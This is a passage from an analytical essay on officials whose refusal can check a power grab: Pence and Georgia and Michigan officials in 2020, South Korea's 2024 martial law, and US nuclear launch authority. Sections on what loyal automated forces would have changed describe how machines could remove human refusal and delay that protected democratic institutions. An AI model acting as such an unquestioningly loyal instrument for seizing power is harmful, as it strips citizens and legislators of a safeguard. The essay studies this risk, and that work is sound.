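5. Congress counted the electoral votes on 6 January, with the vice president presiding.

The new term would begin at noon on 20 January. MPR News' *Congress' role in election results* (2020) reported before the count that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. He would still have won if he had lost any two of the disputed states. Without Michigan and Georgia, which had 16 votes each, he would have had 274. Losing Arizona's 11 as well would have left him with 263 and given Trump 275.

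Trump and his allies therefore pressured many people at once. *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes*, a chapter of the House January 6 Select Committee's final report on the Capitol attack, estimates that Trump or his inner circle tried to sway or publicly condemned state and local officials at least 200 times in two months. Trump often wanted officials not to do something, such as certify a county's results, so they could resist by doing their jobs as usual, which is easier to defend than disobeying an order.

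### Van Langevelde's vote in Michigan

On 17 November the two Republicans on the election board of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, voted against certifying the county's results, but they changed their votes that evening. Just over twenty minutes later, Trump and the chair of the national Republican Party phoned them. One of the two, Monica Palmer, denied that the call put any pressure on her and said it was about her safety. By the next evening both had signed affidavits in which they again opposed certification, but these had no legal effect.

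Michigan's canvassing board, which had two Republicans and two Democrats, met on 23 November. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the state and national Republican parties were demanding a delay. Mother Jones' *In a Blow to Trump, Michigan's Canvassing Board Certifies Election Results* (2020) reported that Republicans hoped to use a no vote to install electors who would support Trump. One Republican member, Norman Shinkle, abstained. If the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, had also abstained, the board would have deadlocked.

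Van Langevelde worked for the Republicans in the Michigan House. He said the law gave him no authority to delay certification by asking for an audit, and he voted with the Democrats. The 3–0 vote (Michigan Public, *Michigan certifies Nov. 3 election results in 3-0 vote*, 2020) confirmed Biden's lead of more than 154,000 votes. Afterwards, people flooded him with messages and turned up at his family's home, and the January 6 Select Committee found that police had to escort him across the state.

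His vote may not have been necessary. John Pirich, a law professor and former state lawyer, told Michigan Public (2020) that if two members refused to certify the result, anyone could have asked an appeals court to do so, and that those members could have faced lawsuits and even criminal charges. A deadlock would have helped Trump only if the Republican leaders of the legislature had used it to appoint his electors. Trump had invited them to the White House three days before the vote, and Mike Shirkey, the Senate leader, had told Trump he would not break Michigan law.

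### Raffensperger's phone call

Brad Raffensperger, a Republican, ran Georgia's elections as secretary of state. Trump tried to phone him at least 18 times, but Raffensperger avoided him because Trump's campaign was suing the state. They spoke for more than an hour on 2 January 2021, after Georgia had recounted every ballot by hand and confirmed that Biden had won.

Trump said he wanted to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin. Raffensperger answered Trump's claims of fraud point by point and told him his data was wrong. Trump then suggested that Raffensperger and his lawyer were letting a crime happen, which he called "a big risk to you". Raffensperger later wrote that he took this as a threat. He thought Trump might set federal investigators on him, and he knew that some of Trump's supporters were already making threats. During the dispute, his wife received sexualised threats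 and someone broke into their daughter-in-law's house. Police also found self-described members of the Oath Keepers, a militia, outside the couple's home.

A false total would have been hard to pass off as genuine, because the paper ballots still existed and the hand count was public. Georgia's electors had also voted more than two weeks earlier. The day after the call, Trump turned to the Justice Department, where Clark's letter was another way to put pressure on Georgia.

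### Pence and the count in Congress

By January Trump had failed to win over officials in three states, but the law professor John Eastman had devised a plan that seemed to need only Vice President Mike Pence, who would preside over the electoral count. Eastman proposed that Pence leave out seven states that Biden had won. Without their 84 electoral votes, Trump would have led by 232 to 222. emptywheel's *I'm Just There to Open the Envelopes* quotes the next steps from Eastman's memo. Pence would declare Trump re-elected. If Democrats insisted that a winner needed 270 votes, he would send the choice to the House of Representatives, where each state's delegation would have one vote and Republicans controlled 26 of the 50.

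No state official could have changed more than 20 electoral votes, the number Pennsylvania had. Under Eastman's theory, Pence could have discarded 84 in one afternoon, so the need to overturn results in several states would no longer have protected the outcome.

Eastman also proposed a milder version, in which Pence would set the disputed states aside until their legislatures chose between rival slates of electors. Republicans had signed false electoral certificates in seven states on 14 December, but no legislature had endorsed them. Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, warned him in *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals* (2021) that even this version broke several provisions of the Electoral Count Act of 1887. Eastman agreed that it did. According to the January 6 Select Committee's *Executive Summary*, he also admitted that he would lose 9–0 in the Supreme Court. Eastman later defended his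 advice in the Claremont Review of Books, writing that the delay would have put pressure on the legislatures to deal with illegality in their elections.

Pence told Trump many times that he had no power to change the result. On the morning of 6 January, Trump phoned him, called him a "wimp" and said that certifying Biden's victory would kill his political career. Trump then told a crowd near the White House that he would win if Pence did the right thing. Just before the count began, Pence released a statement saying that his oath "constrains me from claiming unilateral authority" over which votes to count (Stieber 2021, *Pence*).

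Rioters broke into the Capitol, and some chanted that Pence should be hanged. At 2:24 p.m. Trump tweeted that Pence had lacked courage. A minute later the Secret Service decided that it could no longer protect Pence in his office near the Senate chamber and moved him to safety, coming within 40 feet of the mob on the way. Congress returned that evening and finished the count in the early hours of 7 January.

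### What made these officials hard to capture

Trump could not dismiss any of the three. Only Congress can remove a vice president, through impeachment. Georgia's voters had elected Raffensperger, and Van Langevelde held a state post. If Pence had stayed away, the Senate's president pro tempore, Charles Grassley, would have presided, and Trump could not dismiss him either. Trump therefore could not keep replacing officials until one complied, as Nixon had at the Justice Department.

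Trump also needed officials in at least three states to give in before the count reached Pence, but he could try more than three. If he tried six states, any three were enough, and each had an independent 30% chance of giving in, his chance of success would have been about 26%. This estimate is too high, because some sets of three states had too few electoral votes and each state had several officials to win over.

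The timing also helped, because there was little time to wear officials down. Van Langevelde's board met three weeks before the electors voted, and Pence had to act on a date set by law. But a fixed date can also give a plotter a reason to delay. Joe Neguse, a Democratic congressman, told Sentinel Colorado he had worried that Trump's allies would drag out the debate so that Trump could argue that the count had missed its legally required date of 6 January. This was one reason leaders of both parties resumed the session that night. The 20 January deadline was safer because Trump's term would end at noon that day even if the count was unfinished.

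Publicity made it impossible for officials to comply quietly with Trump's demands. Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, signed his state's certification on camera and silenced his phone when Trump called during the ceremony. After a recording of Trump's call to Raffensperger leaked, Clint Hickman, who chaired the governing board of Arizona's largest county, decided not to return a call from the White House. But publicity also helped angry Trump supporters identify officials to threaten. Al Schmidt, a Republican election official in Philadelphia, testified that threats against him were fairly general until Trump named him on Twitter, and then began to include his relatives' names and ages and photographs of his home.

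The law also supported the officials who refused. More than 60 court rulings had gone against Trump and his supporters, and no White House lawyer thought Pence could reject electoral votes. J. Michael Luttig, a respected conservative former judge for whom Eastman had once worked, publicly backed Pence the day before the count. Michigan's board members risked lawsuits or prosecution if they blocked certification. In Dal Bó's model, personal penalties of this kind make votes more expensive to buy.

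Even so, some officials helped Trump willingly. Doug Mastriano, a Pennsylvania state senator, arranged a hearing at a hotel to promote the fraud claims and led a group of senators to the Oval Office. His colleague Kim Ward told The New York Times that if she had opposed a letter urging Congress to object to Pennsylvania's electoral votes, "I'd get my house bombed tonight". The January 6 Select Committee credits the plan's failure to a "critical mass" of honourable officials and thinks it might have worked if enough of them had given in. This is better evidence for relying on several holders in different places than for relying on one.

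The holders also needed other people to protect them. Police guarded Van Langevelde, and the Secret Service got Pence away from the mob. If machines loyal to Trump had done those jobs, both men could still have refused, but they would have been much less likely to survive.

### Whether Pence's compliance would have been enough

The legal scholar Edward Foley argued on Election Law Blog that Eastman's plan would have failed even with Pence's help. The count requires both chambers of Congress, so the House, led by the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, could have stopped it before it finished. The House could not have begun voting by state delegation until the count was complete. At noon on 20 January, Trump's and Pence's terms would have ended and Pelosi, as Speaker, would have become acting president. Congress could then have resumed the count without Pence and declared Biden the winner.

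Discussing the 2025 count, the Cato Institute argued that Congress only recognises a result the electors have already settled, so the winner takes office even if Congress fails to act.

People closer to the events were less confident. According to The Columbian's *What if path was uncertain if Pence objected to Biden's win*, a group of House Democrats spent weeks planning for Pence to comply and never found a perfect answer. The Dispatch quotes Luttig's testimony that compliance would have brought on a "paralyzing constitutional crisis". Jacob expected the courts to rule against Pence, but warned that there would be "no neutral arbiter" if they stayed out. Even Foley thought the dispute might depend on whether the Pentagon recognised Pelosi or Trump as commander-in-chief, which means a few generals could have decided the outcome. He trusted General Mark Milley, the country's top military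 officer, to follow the Constitution.

If Pence had complied, others might also have acted differently. On the night of 5 January, Eastman emailed Jacob that Pennsylvania's legislature now looked ready to change its electors if Pence went ahead (Jacob and Eastman 2021). He may have been exaggerating, because Pennsylvania lawmakers had asked congressional leaders only for a postponement. Still, legislators who would not act first might have followed a vice president, much as soldiers join whichever side they expect to win.

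If Foley's argument is correct, Pence's help would not have been enough to keep Trump in power. Pence was still a chokepoint, because the plan needed his help, though other people could have stopped it after him. By 6 January Trump had no other plausible legal route. His allies in Congress could object to a state's votes, but rejecting them took a majority in both chambers, and Democrats controlled the House. If Pence's compliance would have given Trump even a 20% chance of staying in office, his refusal mattered a great deal.

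### Who holds the posts now

Even an official whom nobody can dismiss can be replaced when their term ends. Van Langevelde's term ended in January 2021, and the Michigan Republican Party did not nominate him for another. In 2024, Trump replaced Pence on the ticket with J.D. Vance, who had told ABC News that year that he would have asked the disputed states for competing slates of electors and let Congress fight over them. But Raffensperger won re-election in 2022 after beating a Trump-endorsed primary opponent.

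About two in five of the local officials who ran the 2020 election left their jobs before the 2024 election cycle, according to Bipartisan Policy Center research reported by Connecticut Public (2025). Departures were especially common in large jurisdictions, which the Trump campaign often targeted with false claims. Some of these officials would have retired anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many left because of threats.

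The threats have continued. In a survey of local election officials early in 2026, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, found that 32% had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, down from 38% in the 2025 survey. Some 14% reported threats specifically, and about two-thirds of those had received one in person. More than half of respondents worried that such treatment would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers. American Democracy Minute's *New Survey Finds Election Officials Are Worried About Midterm Election Interference* (2026) reported that half worried about political leaders interfering in their work.

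These percentages may be off by more than the stated three-point margin of error. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026) reports that 834 of the 8,760 people invited responded, and officials who had received threats may have been more willing to answer.

The people who fill these posts may also share beliefs that lead them to give in together. Smidt (2025) surveyed Michigan's county canvassers, the officials who certify local results. They tended to be older women who had lived in their communities over ten years longer than a typical resident, but their views on elections largely followed the same party lines as those of the state's voters. If most supporters of one party believe an election was stolen, canvassers from that party may believe it too, and a plotter would not need to threaten them individually.

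### Taking the choice away from the vice president

Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act in December 2022. It makes the vice president's role in counting electoral votes "solely ministerial", so the vice president has no power to accept or reject votes or settle disputes about them. The Act also raises the number of members needed to force a debate on an objection to a state's result from one in each chamber to a fifth of each chamber.

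The lead sponsors, Senators Susan Collins and Joe Manchin, wanted to replace an 1887 law that they considered archaic and ambiguous. Eastman had used doubts about the vice president's powers to argue that Pence had a choice. Pence chose well, but a system that relies on the vice president's character works only if every later one does too. If each had a 95% chance of refusing, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten would comply. Vice presidents are often candidates in the election whose votes they count. Jacob testified that Pence could not believe the framers of the Constitution would have given such a person the decisive say.

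Removing the choice also gives a plotter less reason to threaten the officeholder. Foley pointed out, however, that a future vice president could try to declare the new Act unconstitutional and ignore it, as Eastman wanted Pence to do with the old one. Foley thought a clearer law would make such a move more brazen, but that only a constitutional amendment could rule it out.

A vice president who must count whatever the states lawfully certify also cannot stop a false certificate. The Act leaves that to the courts, which can order a state to correct its certificate before the electors vote. A plotter who might once have tried to influence the vice president now has more reason to try to influence governors and judges.

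## South Korea's martial law of December 2024

When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, he could dismiss every minister whose signature he needed, unlike Trump, who could not dismiss the officials who blocked him in 2020. Yoon also needed hundreds of soldiers and police to shut down the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The few ministers and the much larger armed force dealt with him within a few hours of each other and behaved very differently.

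Yoon, a conservative, had taken office in 2022 and was in constant conflict with the opposition-controlled Assembly, which had brought 22 impeachment motions against officials and was trying to cut his budget. The constitution allows martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand this. So Yoon could keep martial law in force only if fewer than 151 members could meet and vote to lift it.

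### A two-minute cabinet meeting

According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, the president must put martial law before the cabinet for deliberation, and the prime minister and the ministers concerned must countersign the written act. The cabinet's opinion does not bind the president, so refusing to countersign is the closest thing ministers have to a veto.

Yoon called a few ministers to his office that evening and sent for more later. Prosecutors argued that he had not planned a formal meeting until Prime Minister Han Duck-soo suggested one. Yoon swore that he had planned it all along. In November 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal of perjury over this claim, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). Han phoned the agriculture minister, Song Mi-ryeong, to hurry her. According to Financial News, she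 testified that he had never done this before and that she learned about martial law only when she arrived.

The cabinet had 21 members, including the president, and needed 11 present for a quorum. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the Constitutional Court verdict that removed Yoon from office, counts Han and nine other ministers at the meeting. With Yoon, that made exactly 11, so any minister could have broken the quorum by walking out. JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* describes testimony that Han held up fingers to show another minister the numbers four and one. His trial judges took this as a sign that he was tracking the quorum.

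Security cameras recorded what followed. At about 10:04 p.m. the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, and the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, were trying to change Yoon's mind while Han sat silent. Choi later testified that Yoon told him everything was ready and there was no turning back. The formal meeting lasted from 10:16 to 10:18. Han nodded to Yoon as Yoon left to announce martial law. Five minutes later Choi asked Han why he had not actively opposed it, and Han replied that he had opposed it. Financial News' *He nodded as Yoon went to declare martial law* (2026) takes this timeline from the judgment in Han's trial.

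Han told parliament that everyone at the meeting had objected or expressed worry. But the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, who said he had recommended martial law, testified that at least one minister had supported it (The Korea Times, 2025). Han admitted at his trial that he had never used the word "oppose" to Yoon.

### Signatures three days late

After the announcement, Han asked the ministers to sign a document. One of those present described it as proof of attendance, not consent. According to Song's testimony in Asia Business Daily, Choi answered, "I will do the work, but I cannot sign." Song said she would also find it difficult to sign, and Han told her to do as she saw fit.

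Choi's answer explains why the ministers' refusal had so little effect. They refused to sign the decree but kept running their ministries, and Yoon needed that work more than their signatures. He had already declared martial law without any countersignatures, as Groza had issued orders without King Michael's signature.

Nobody had countersigned the original proclamation. This did not delay any soldiers, but it was a serious problem for anyone who might have to defend the decree in court. On 6 December a presidential secretary, Kang Eui-gu, drafted a cover page for the proclamation and had Yoon, Han and the defence minister sign it to hide the omission. Han later asked for the document to be destroyed because he feared a scandal. The Korea Times (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld an 18-month prison sentence for Kang in August 2026.

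The ministers might have achieved more by walking out and denying Yoon a quorum than by leaving the form unsigned, since an appeals court later found that he had probably tried to meet the minimum legal requirements. But Yoon went ahead without the signatures, and he could have gone ahead without a quorum too, or kept summoning ministers until he had one. The ministers also had only minutes to decide, and some had just learned why they were there.

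### How the troops ran out of time

Yoon announced martial law on television just before 10:30 p.m. General Park An-su, whom he had made martial law commander, told parliament two days later that he had not known about the deployment to the Assembly. The defence minister had given that order himself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Claims "Mandated by the President"*.

The police largely did what Yoon wanted. He phoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some legislators climbed over the wall, and others never got in. But before the full blockade, the police had let legislators through the gates for about half an hour.

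The army was slower. Special forces were to arrive by helicopter, but Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the Capital Defense Command, three times refused them clearance to fly over Seoul because nobody would tell him what the flights were for. This delayed the operation by about 40 minutes. The first helicopters landed shortly before midnight, and at about 12:30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and climbed into the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled up furniture and were spraying fire extinguishers.

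The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there". The defence minister claimed that Yoon had meant military agents, not lawmakers (the two words sound alike in Korean). Asia Business Daily's *Records of the Impeachment Trial* reports that Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, denied receiving any order to pull people out. One of his officers, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, testified that Lee had given him such an order. Cho said he had told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge over the Han River.

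Other people objected or stalled in less dramatic ways. The counterintelligence command's lawyers objected to seizing election servers, and some of the agents sent to do it waited at a motorway rest stop or ate noodles in a convenience store. The interior minister relayed an order to cut off power and water to media outlets critical of the government, but none of them lost either. A different group of soldiers did carry out their orders at the election commission's headquarters, where they took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems.

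At about 1 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, with 18 members of Yoon's own party in favor. No soldier had reached the chamber. The troops withdrew, and at about 4:30 a.m. the cabinet met again and lifted martial law.

### Slow compliance as refusal

The Constitutional Court held that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police were passive in carrying out their orders. Few of the soldiers and police openly disobeyed, so a model that sorts holders into those who comply and those who refuse would count most of them as complying.

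Delay can still defeat an operation that has a deadline, even if everyone involved obeys. Suppose troops have 150 minutes to stop a vote and must complete 12 steps in sequence, each planned to take ten minutes. They should finish with 30 minutes to spare. If the person responsible for each step takes three extra minutes, the troops will be six minutes too late.

Slow compliance protects subordinates in a way open refusal does not. Nixon could dismiss Richardson because Richardson had refused. A commander cannot easily punish an officer for asking what a flight is for, and may not notice a three-minute delay. Finding a replacement would probably take longer than the delay. Slow compliance also takes less courage, so more people are likely to manage it.

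Delay by soldiers works only if somebody else can use the time. The legislators needed the extra minutes to get inside the Assembly and vote. If they had been abroad or in prison, Yoon could have waited out the delay. Delays of a few minutes are also useless against a leader who takes years to dismantle the limits on his office.

The soldiers had several reasons to hesitate. Thousands of people had gathered outside the Assembly, and many were filming. South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 over a military takeover and the killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, so officers had reason to fear a trial. The live broadcasts also let each unit see that others were holding back. This matters if soldiers want to be on the side that others join, as they do in Singh's account of coups.

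### The presidential guard changes its mind

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The vote suspended him from office, but he stayed in the presidential residence and ignored summonses from investigators. They then obtained a warrant to detain him.

On 3 January 2025 about 100 investigators and police officers went to the residence. About 200 guards and soldiers blocked the way with vehicles and linked arms, and the investigators gave up after more than five hours. On 15 January about 3,000 police arrived with ladders and wire cutters. Most of the guards stayed indoors or stood aside, and the investigators had detained Yoon by mid-morning. He said he was going with them to prevent bloodshed.

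Having more police helped, but the guards' position had also changed in those 12 days. Their chief had resigned on 10 January and gone to the police for questioning. The defence ministry had made clear that soldiers attached to the guard should not block the warrant. Investigators had also written to the guard service, warning that anyone who obstructed them could be prosecuted and lose their job and pension. They promised that those who ignored an order to obstruct would not be penalised.

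On 3 January the guards had acted together under one superior. The letter gave each of them a separate reason to step back, and the deputy chief who took over wanted to keep resisting but could not hold them together. Yoon was also suspended as president by then and unlikely ever to reward anyone's loyalty. Because guards faced personal penalties for complying, he would have had to offer each of them more to cooperate, as Dal Bó's model of bribery would suggest.

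The guards' conduct is also evidence that large groups don't always protect a democracy. Two hundred people shielded Yoon from a lawful warrant at the first attempt, and they might have done so again if nobody had worked to divide them.

### The verdicts

On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The judges accepted that the opposition had used impeachment unusually often and said the opposition should have sought compromise. But they held that Yoon could have responded by constitutional means, and they rejected his claim that martial law had been only a warning to the public. Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, notes that removal needed six votes when only eight of the nine seats were filled. Three judges could therefore have kept Yoon in office, but all eight voted to remove him, 111 days after receiving the case.

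In February 2026, a Seoul court convicted Yoon and several others of insurrection. The table lists the sentences from that trial and Han's sentence from a separate trial.

| Defendant | Role in December 2024 | Trial sentence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years | Appeal pending |
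| Noh Sang-won | Former defence intelligence commander | 18 years | Appeal pending |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years | Appeal pending |
| Kim Bong-sik | Seoul police chief | 10 years | Appeal pending |
| Mok Hyun-tae | Head of the Assembly's police guard | 3 years | Appeal pending |
| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | 23 years, cut to 15 on appeal | Supreme Court ordered a retrial |

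Prosecutors have asked the appeals court to sentence Yoon to death, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). One of his sentences became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison for violating ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using the presidential guard to resist arrest. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that nine ministers either were not called to the cabinet meeting or heard about it too late.

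On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut the prison sentences of Yoon and his defence minister from 30 years to 23 each for sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Yeo In-hyung, the counterintelligence commander, received ten years. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) explains the charges.

Han's case matters most for future ministers. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court held that he was not guilty for suggesting the cabinet meeting and helping to summon ministers, but it held him responsible for his actions after the declaration, including pressing ministers to sign and discussing the blockade of the Assembly and cuts to media outlets' power and water. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the court also upheld his conviction for falsifying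 the proclamation. A minister who helps to assemble a quorum may therefore escape punishment, although a cabinet has its best chance to stop a president before the announcement. In separate cases, trial courts sentenced the justice minister to 25 years and the interior minister to seven. Such long sentences should still make ministers warier of signing or carrying out a martial law decree.

### Whether bad planning saved the Assembly

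Yoon might have failed even with eager soldiers. He chose a Tuesday, when many legislators were in Seoul, and announced martial law on television before his troops were in place. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the judges who sentenced him to life took into account that the plan was not highly sophisticated and that efforts had been made to limit live ammunition and physical force. Some of the soldiers' restraint may therefore have come from their orders. However, The Korea Times (2024) reported that prosecutors alleged Yoon had authorised troops to shoot if necessary to get into the Assembly.

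The helicopters landed nearly 80 minutes after the announcement. The colonel who withheld clearance accounts for about 40 of those minutes and the plan itself for the rest, which roughly indicates how much each explanation contributes. If the soldiers had arrived 40 minutes earlier, they would have found fewer legislators inside, though nobody can say whether they would have dragged them out.

Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* reports the special prosecutor's finding that Yoon started preparing by October 2023 at the latest. More than a year later, his martial law commander still had not heard of the main operation. Incompetence may explain this, but Yoon may also have hidden the plan because he expected subordinates to object or leak it, which would have kept them from rehearsing it. If so, the refusal check caused part of the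 bad planning.

### The legislators' part

Legislators, rather than reluctant soldiers, lifted martial law, and legislators are also a small group. The motion needed 151 votes, and the 172 members from outside Yoon's party who took part would have been enough without the 18 from his own.

This weakens the idea that the soldiers succeeded where the ministers failed because there were more soldiers. The ministers owed their jobs to Yoon, while voters had chosen the legislators, most of whom belonged to parties that opposed him. The constitution also let the Assembly bind the president by a vote, whereas the cabinet could only advise him. Both differences would have mattered even if the two groups had been the same size. The judges who removed Yoon were fewer than the ministers, and he could not dismiss them either.

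The legislators' numbers helped them in one respect. To block the vote to end martial law, Yoon had to keep at least 150 of the 300 members away while they were converging on the building from all over the city. The police stopped some of them, but not enough. If ending martial law had depended on the speaker's signature alone, soldiers would have needed to find only one person.

The legislators might not have finished voting if the soldiers had not delayed. Their vote gave the soldiers a lawful instruction to leave, without which the officers would have faced hours of further orders from the president.

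### What machines would have changed

An automated force would have changed little in the cabinet room, because Yoon went ahead over the ministers' objections and without their signatures. Its main effect would have been at the Assembly. Software that accepted the defence minister's authority would have cleared the helicopters at once, and machines would not have stopped at the bridge or gone to eat noodles. An automated police line could have closed every gate within minutes of the announcement. The crowd could still have stood in the way, but it held the soldiers back largely because the soldiers did not want to hurt people.

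Machines would also have made the plan easier to keep secret and rehearse, since Yoon would not have had to worry about officers leaking it. They would therefore have removed some of the bad planning as well as the reluctance.

The legislators could still have voted if enough of them had reached the chamber, but the effect of their vote would have depended on how the machines were configured. If the machines had been required to stand down after such a vote, it would have been more powerful than it was in 2024, when Yoon took more than three hours to comply. Machines that took orders only from the president could have kept operating despite the vote.

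The same problem would have returned in January 2025. Investigators divided the presidential guard by threatening its members' jobs and pensions, which would not have worked on machines. If loyal machines had surrounded the residence, the Constitutional Court could still have removed Yoon from office, but the police might have had no way to arrest him.

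## Nuclear launch orders, China's high command and automated forces

In South Korea, hundreds of reluctant soldiers and police gave the legislators time to vote. Nuclear forces allow much less time for such delay, because a missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes. A few people can release overwhelming force, and everyone below them trains to carry out a genuine order at once. An army that relied on machines might also be controlled by only a few people. Although nuclear weapons are of little use for occupying a capital, the nuclear system is the closest existing example of how refusal works when so few people control so much force.

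### One person orders and the crews act in pairs

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. If there is time, the president consults advisers first. The order then goes to the armed forces, who check that it is genuine, and finally to the crews who control the weapons. For land-based missiles, two officers in a control centre turn their keys, which sends a "launch vote" to missiles in their squadron, and two such votes launch them (Wellerstein, 2017, *The President and the Bomb, Part III*).

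People who have worked in the system disagree about who stands between the president and the crews. Wellerstein, a historian, found Air Force doctrine from 2015 that sends the order through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. William Perry, a former defence secretary, confirmed that the defence secretary is not in the chain. But Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defence, put the defence secretary in the chain and left the chairman out when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 (official record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, told Wellerstein that the order was supposed to go straight from the Pentagon's war room to the crews.

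The disagreement matters because an official's refusal can't stop an order that can be sent another way. If an official refused, the president could adopt whichever interpretation of the rules gave that official no role.

### Why two keys do not restrain a president

The Air Force uses its two-person rule to prevent a single person from launching a weapon by accident or out of malice. Senator Tom Udall pointed out at the hearing that the president is the only exception to this rule in the nuclear chain of command.

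The rule protects far better against a rogue crew than against a superior's order to launch. Suppose a squadron has five crews of two, and any two crews can launch its missiles. If each officer independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to launch without an order, the chance that at least two full crews are willing is about one in 100 billion. Now suppose a genuine order arrives and each officer has a one-in-five chance of refusing, so that on average two of the ten refuse. Each crew complies with probability 0.8², or 64%, and at least two of the five crews comply, enough to launch, about 94% of the time.

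Both officers in a crew must agree, which makes an unauthorised launch harder, but the squadron can launch without three of its crews, so a refusal is easier to get around. Spare crews also let the force fire back after an attack has destroyed some of its control centres. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the senators that nuclear command faces an "always-never dilemma", in which the weapons must always be available when the president needs them and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help with one aim can hinder the other, and an officer who might refuse a genuine order makes the weapons less dependable.

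Officers who share the same training may also refuse together. If either all of them refused or none did, the order would fail 20% of the time instead of 6%. An order strange enough to trouble every officer is therefore easier to stop than one that troubles only a few.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to become a missile launch officer. After class he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* quotes him explaining that he had assumed there were "some sort of checks and balances" to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

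Hering kept asking and found the answers unsatisfactory, so the Air Force disqualified him from missile duty and forced him out. Wellerstein, who traced him decades later and drew on Hering's journal, thinks the case shows what the armed forces mean by a "reliable" officer. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes his question as coming from inside the system and having no good answer.

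The Air Force replaced Hering because he might one day hesitate, although he had not disobeyed any order. Replacing a holder is most efficient when it happens this early, years before anyone needs his cooperation. The Air Force had a respectable reason, since an enemy would have less to fear if it thought American crews might not fire. But removing such officers, like dismissing prosecutors who refuse orders, tends to leave more compliant people in place.

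### The disputed instruction of August 1974

According to a well-known story, in the last days of Nixon's presidency his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, arranged for military commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out any nuclear strike the president ordered. Coffee or Die, a magazine for military readers, repeats this as fact. But History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* treats the claim that he thwarted possible orders to use troops or nuclear weapons as a myth. It notes that Schlesinger's obituaries relied largely on old headlines and his own memoir.

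Nixon ordered no nuclear strike, so even if Schlesinger gave the instruction, nobody knows whether the commanders would have followed it. If Perry was right about the chain of command, they had no legal duty to wait for the defence secretary. The instruction would have been an unofficial two-person rule for the president, imposed by the president's own appointee. A similar instruction could also let a worse defence secretary obstruct a better president.

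### General Kehler's answer to the senators

The 2017 hearing was the first on the subject by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Senator Chris Murphy said that the senators were worried about President Trump's stability. Their main military witness was General Robert Kehler, who had led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013. Strategic Command controls the country's long-range nuclear forces.

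In his written testimony, *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), Kehler said that military personnel must follow legal orders and must question, and ultimately refuse, illegal ones. Nuclear orders must meet the same tests as any others. The attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause disproportionate harm. When Senator Ben Cardin asked whether he would have felt entitled to disobey a presidential order that failed the proportionality test, Kehler said yes.

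Senator Ron Johnson then asked about an order that had skipped the usual process. Kehler replied that he would have said, "I have a question about this," and that he was not ready to proceed. Johnson asked what would happen next, and Kehler said he did not know exactly.

McKeon was more definite. He said the president would probably ask the defence secretary to order the commander to comply. If that failed, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander", although McKeon thought the country would then be in a real constitutional crisis. Nixon searched for a willing official in the same way at the Justice Department, but outsiders would have less time to react to a nuclear launch order.

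There is more room to refuse a nuclear launch order when the president initiates it than when the military has reported an attack. Feaver distinguished between the military waking the president to report an attack and the president waking the military to order one. In the first situation, the president has minutes to decide, and Feaver expected the system to carry out the order. In the second, the president would need the cooperation of many people, who would ask what was going on. A president who wanted to misuse the weapons would usually be in the second situation, unless he could make it look like the first.

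Even with time to spare, few people would be able to judge the order. Kehler wrote that senior leaders should resolve legal doubts for the crews, who must have "complete confidence" that they have done so. A handful of people may therefore decide whether an order is lawful for the thousands who handle the weapons. Lawyers also review many attack options in advance. If the president chooses one of these, the commander has fewer grounds to object because lawyers have already approved the plan, though they cannot have approved the president's reasons for using it.

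The witnesses also did not know what legal standard an objecting officer would have to apply. Senator Todd Young asked whether an order would be illegal only if no reasonable person could think it proportionate. McKeon, a lawyer, knew of no standard that strict, and Kehler said he couldn't describe the standard off the top of his head.

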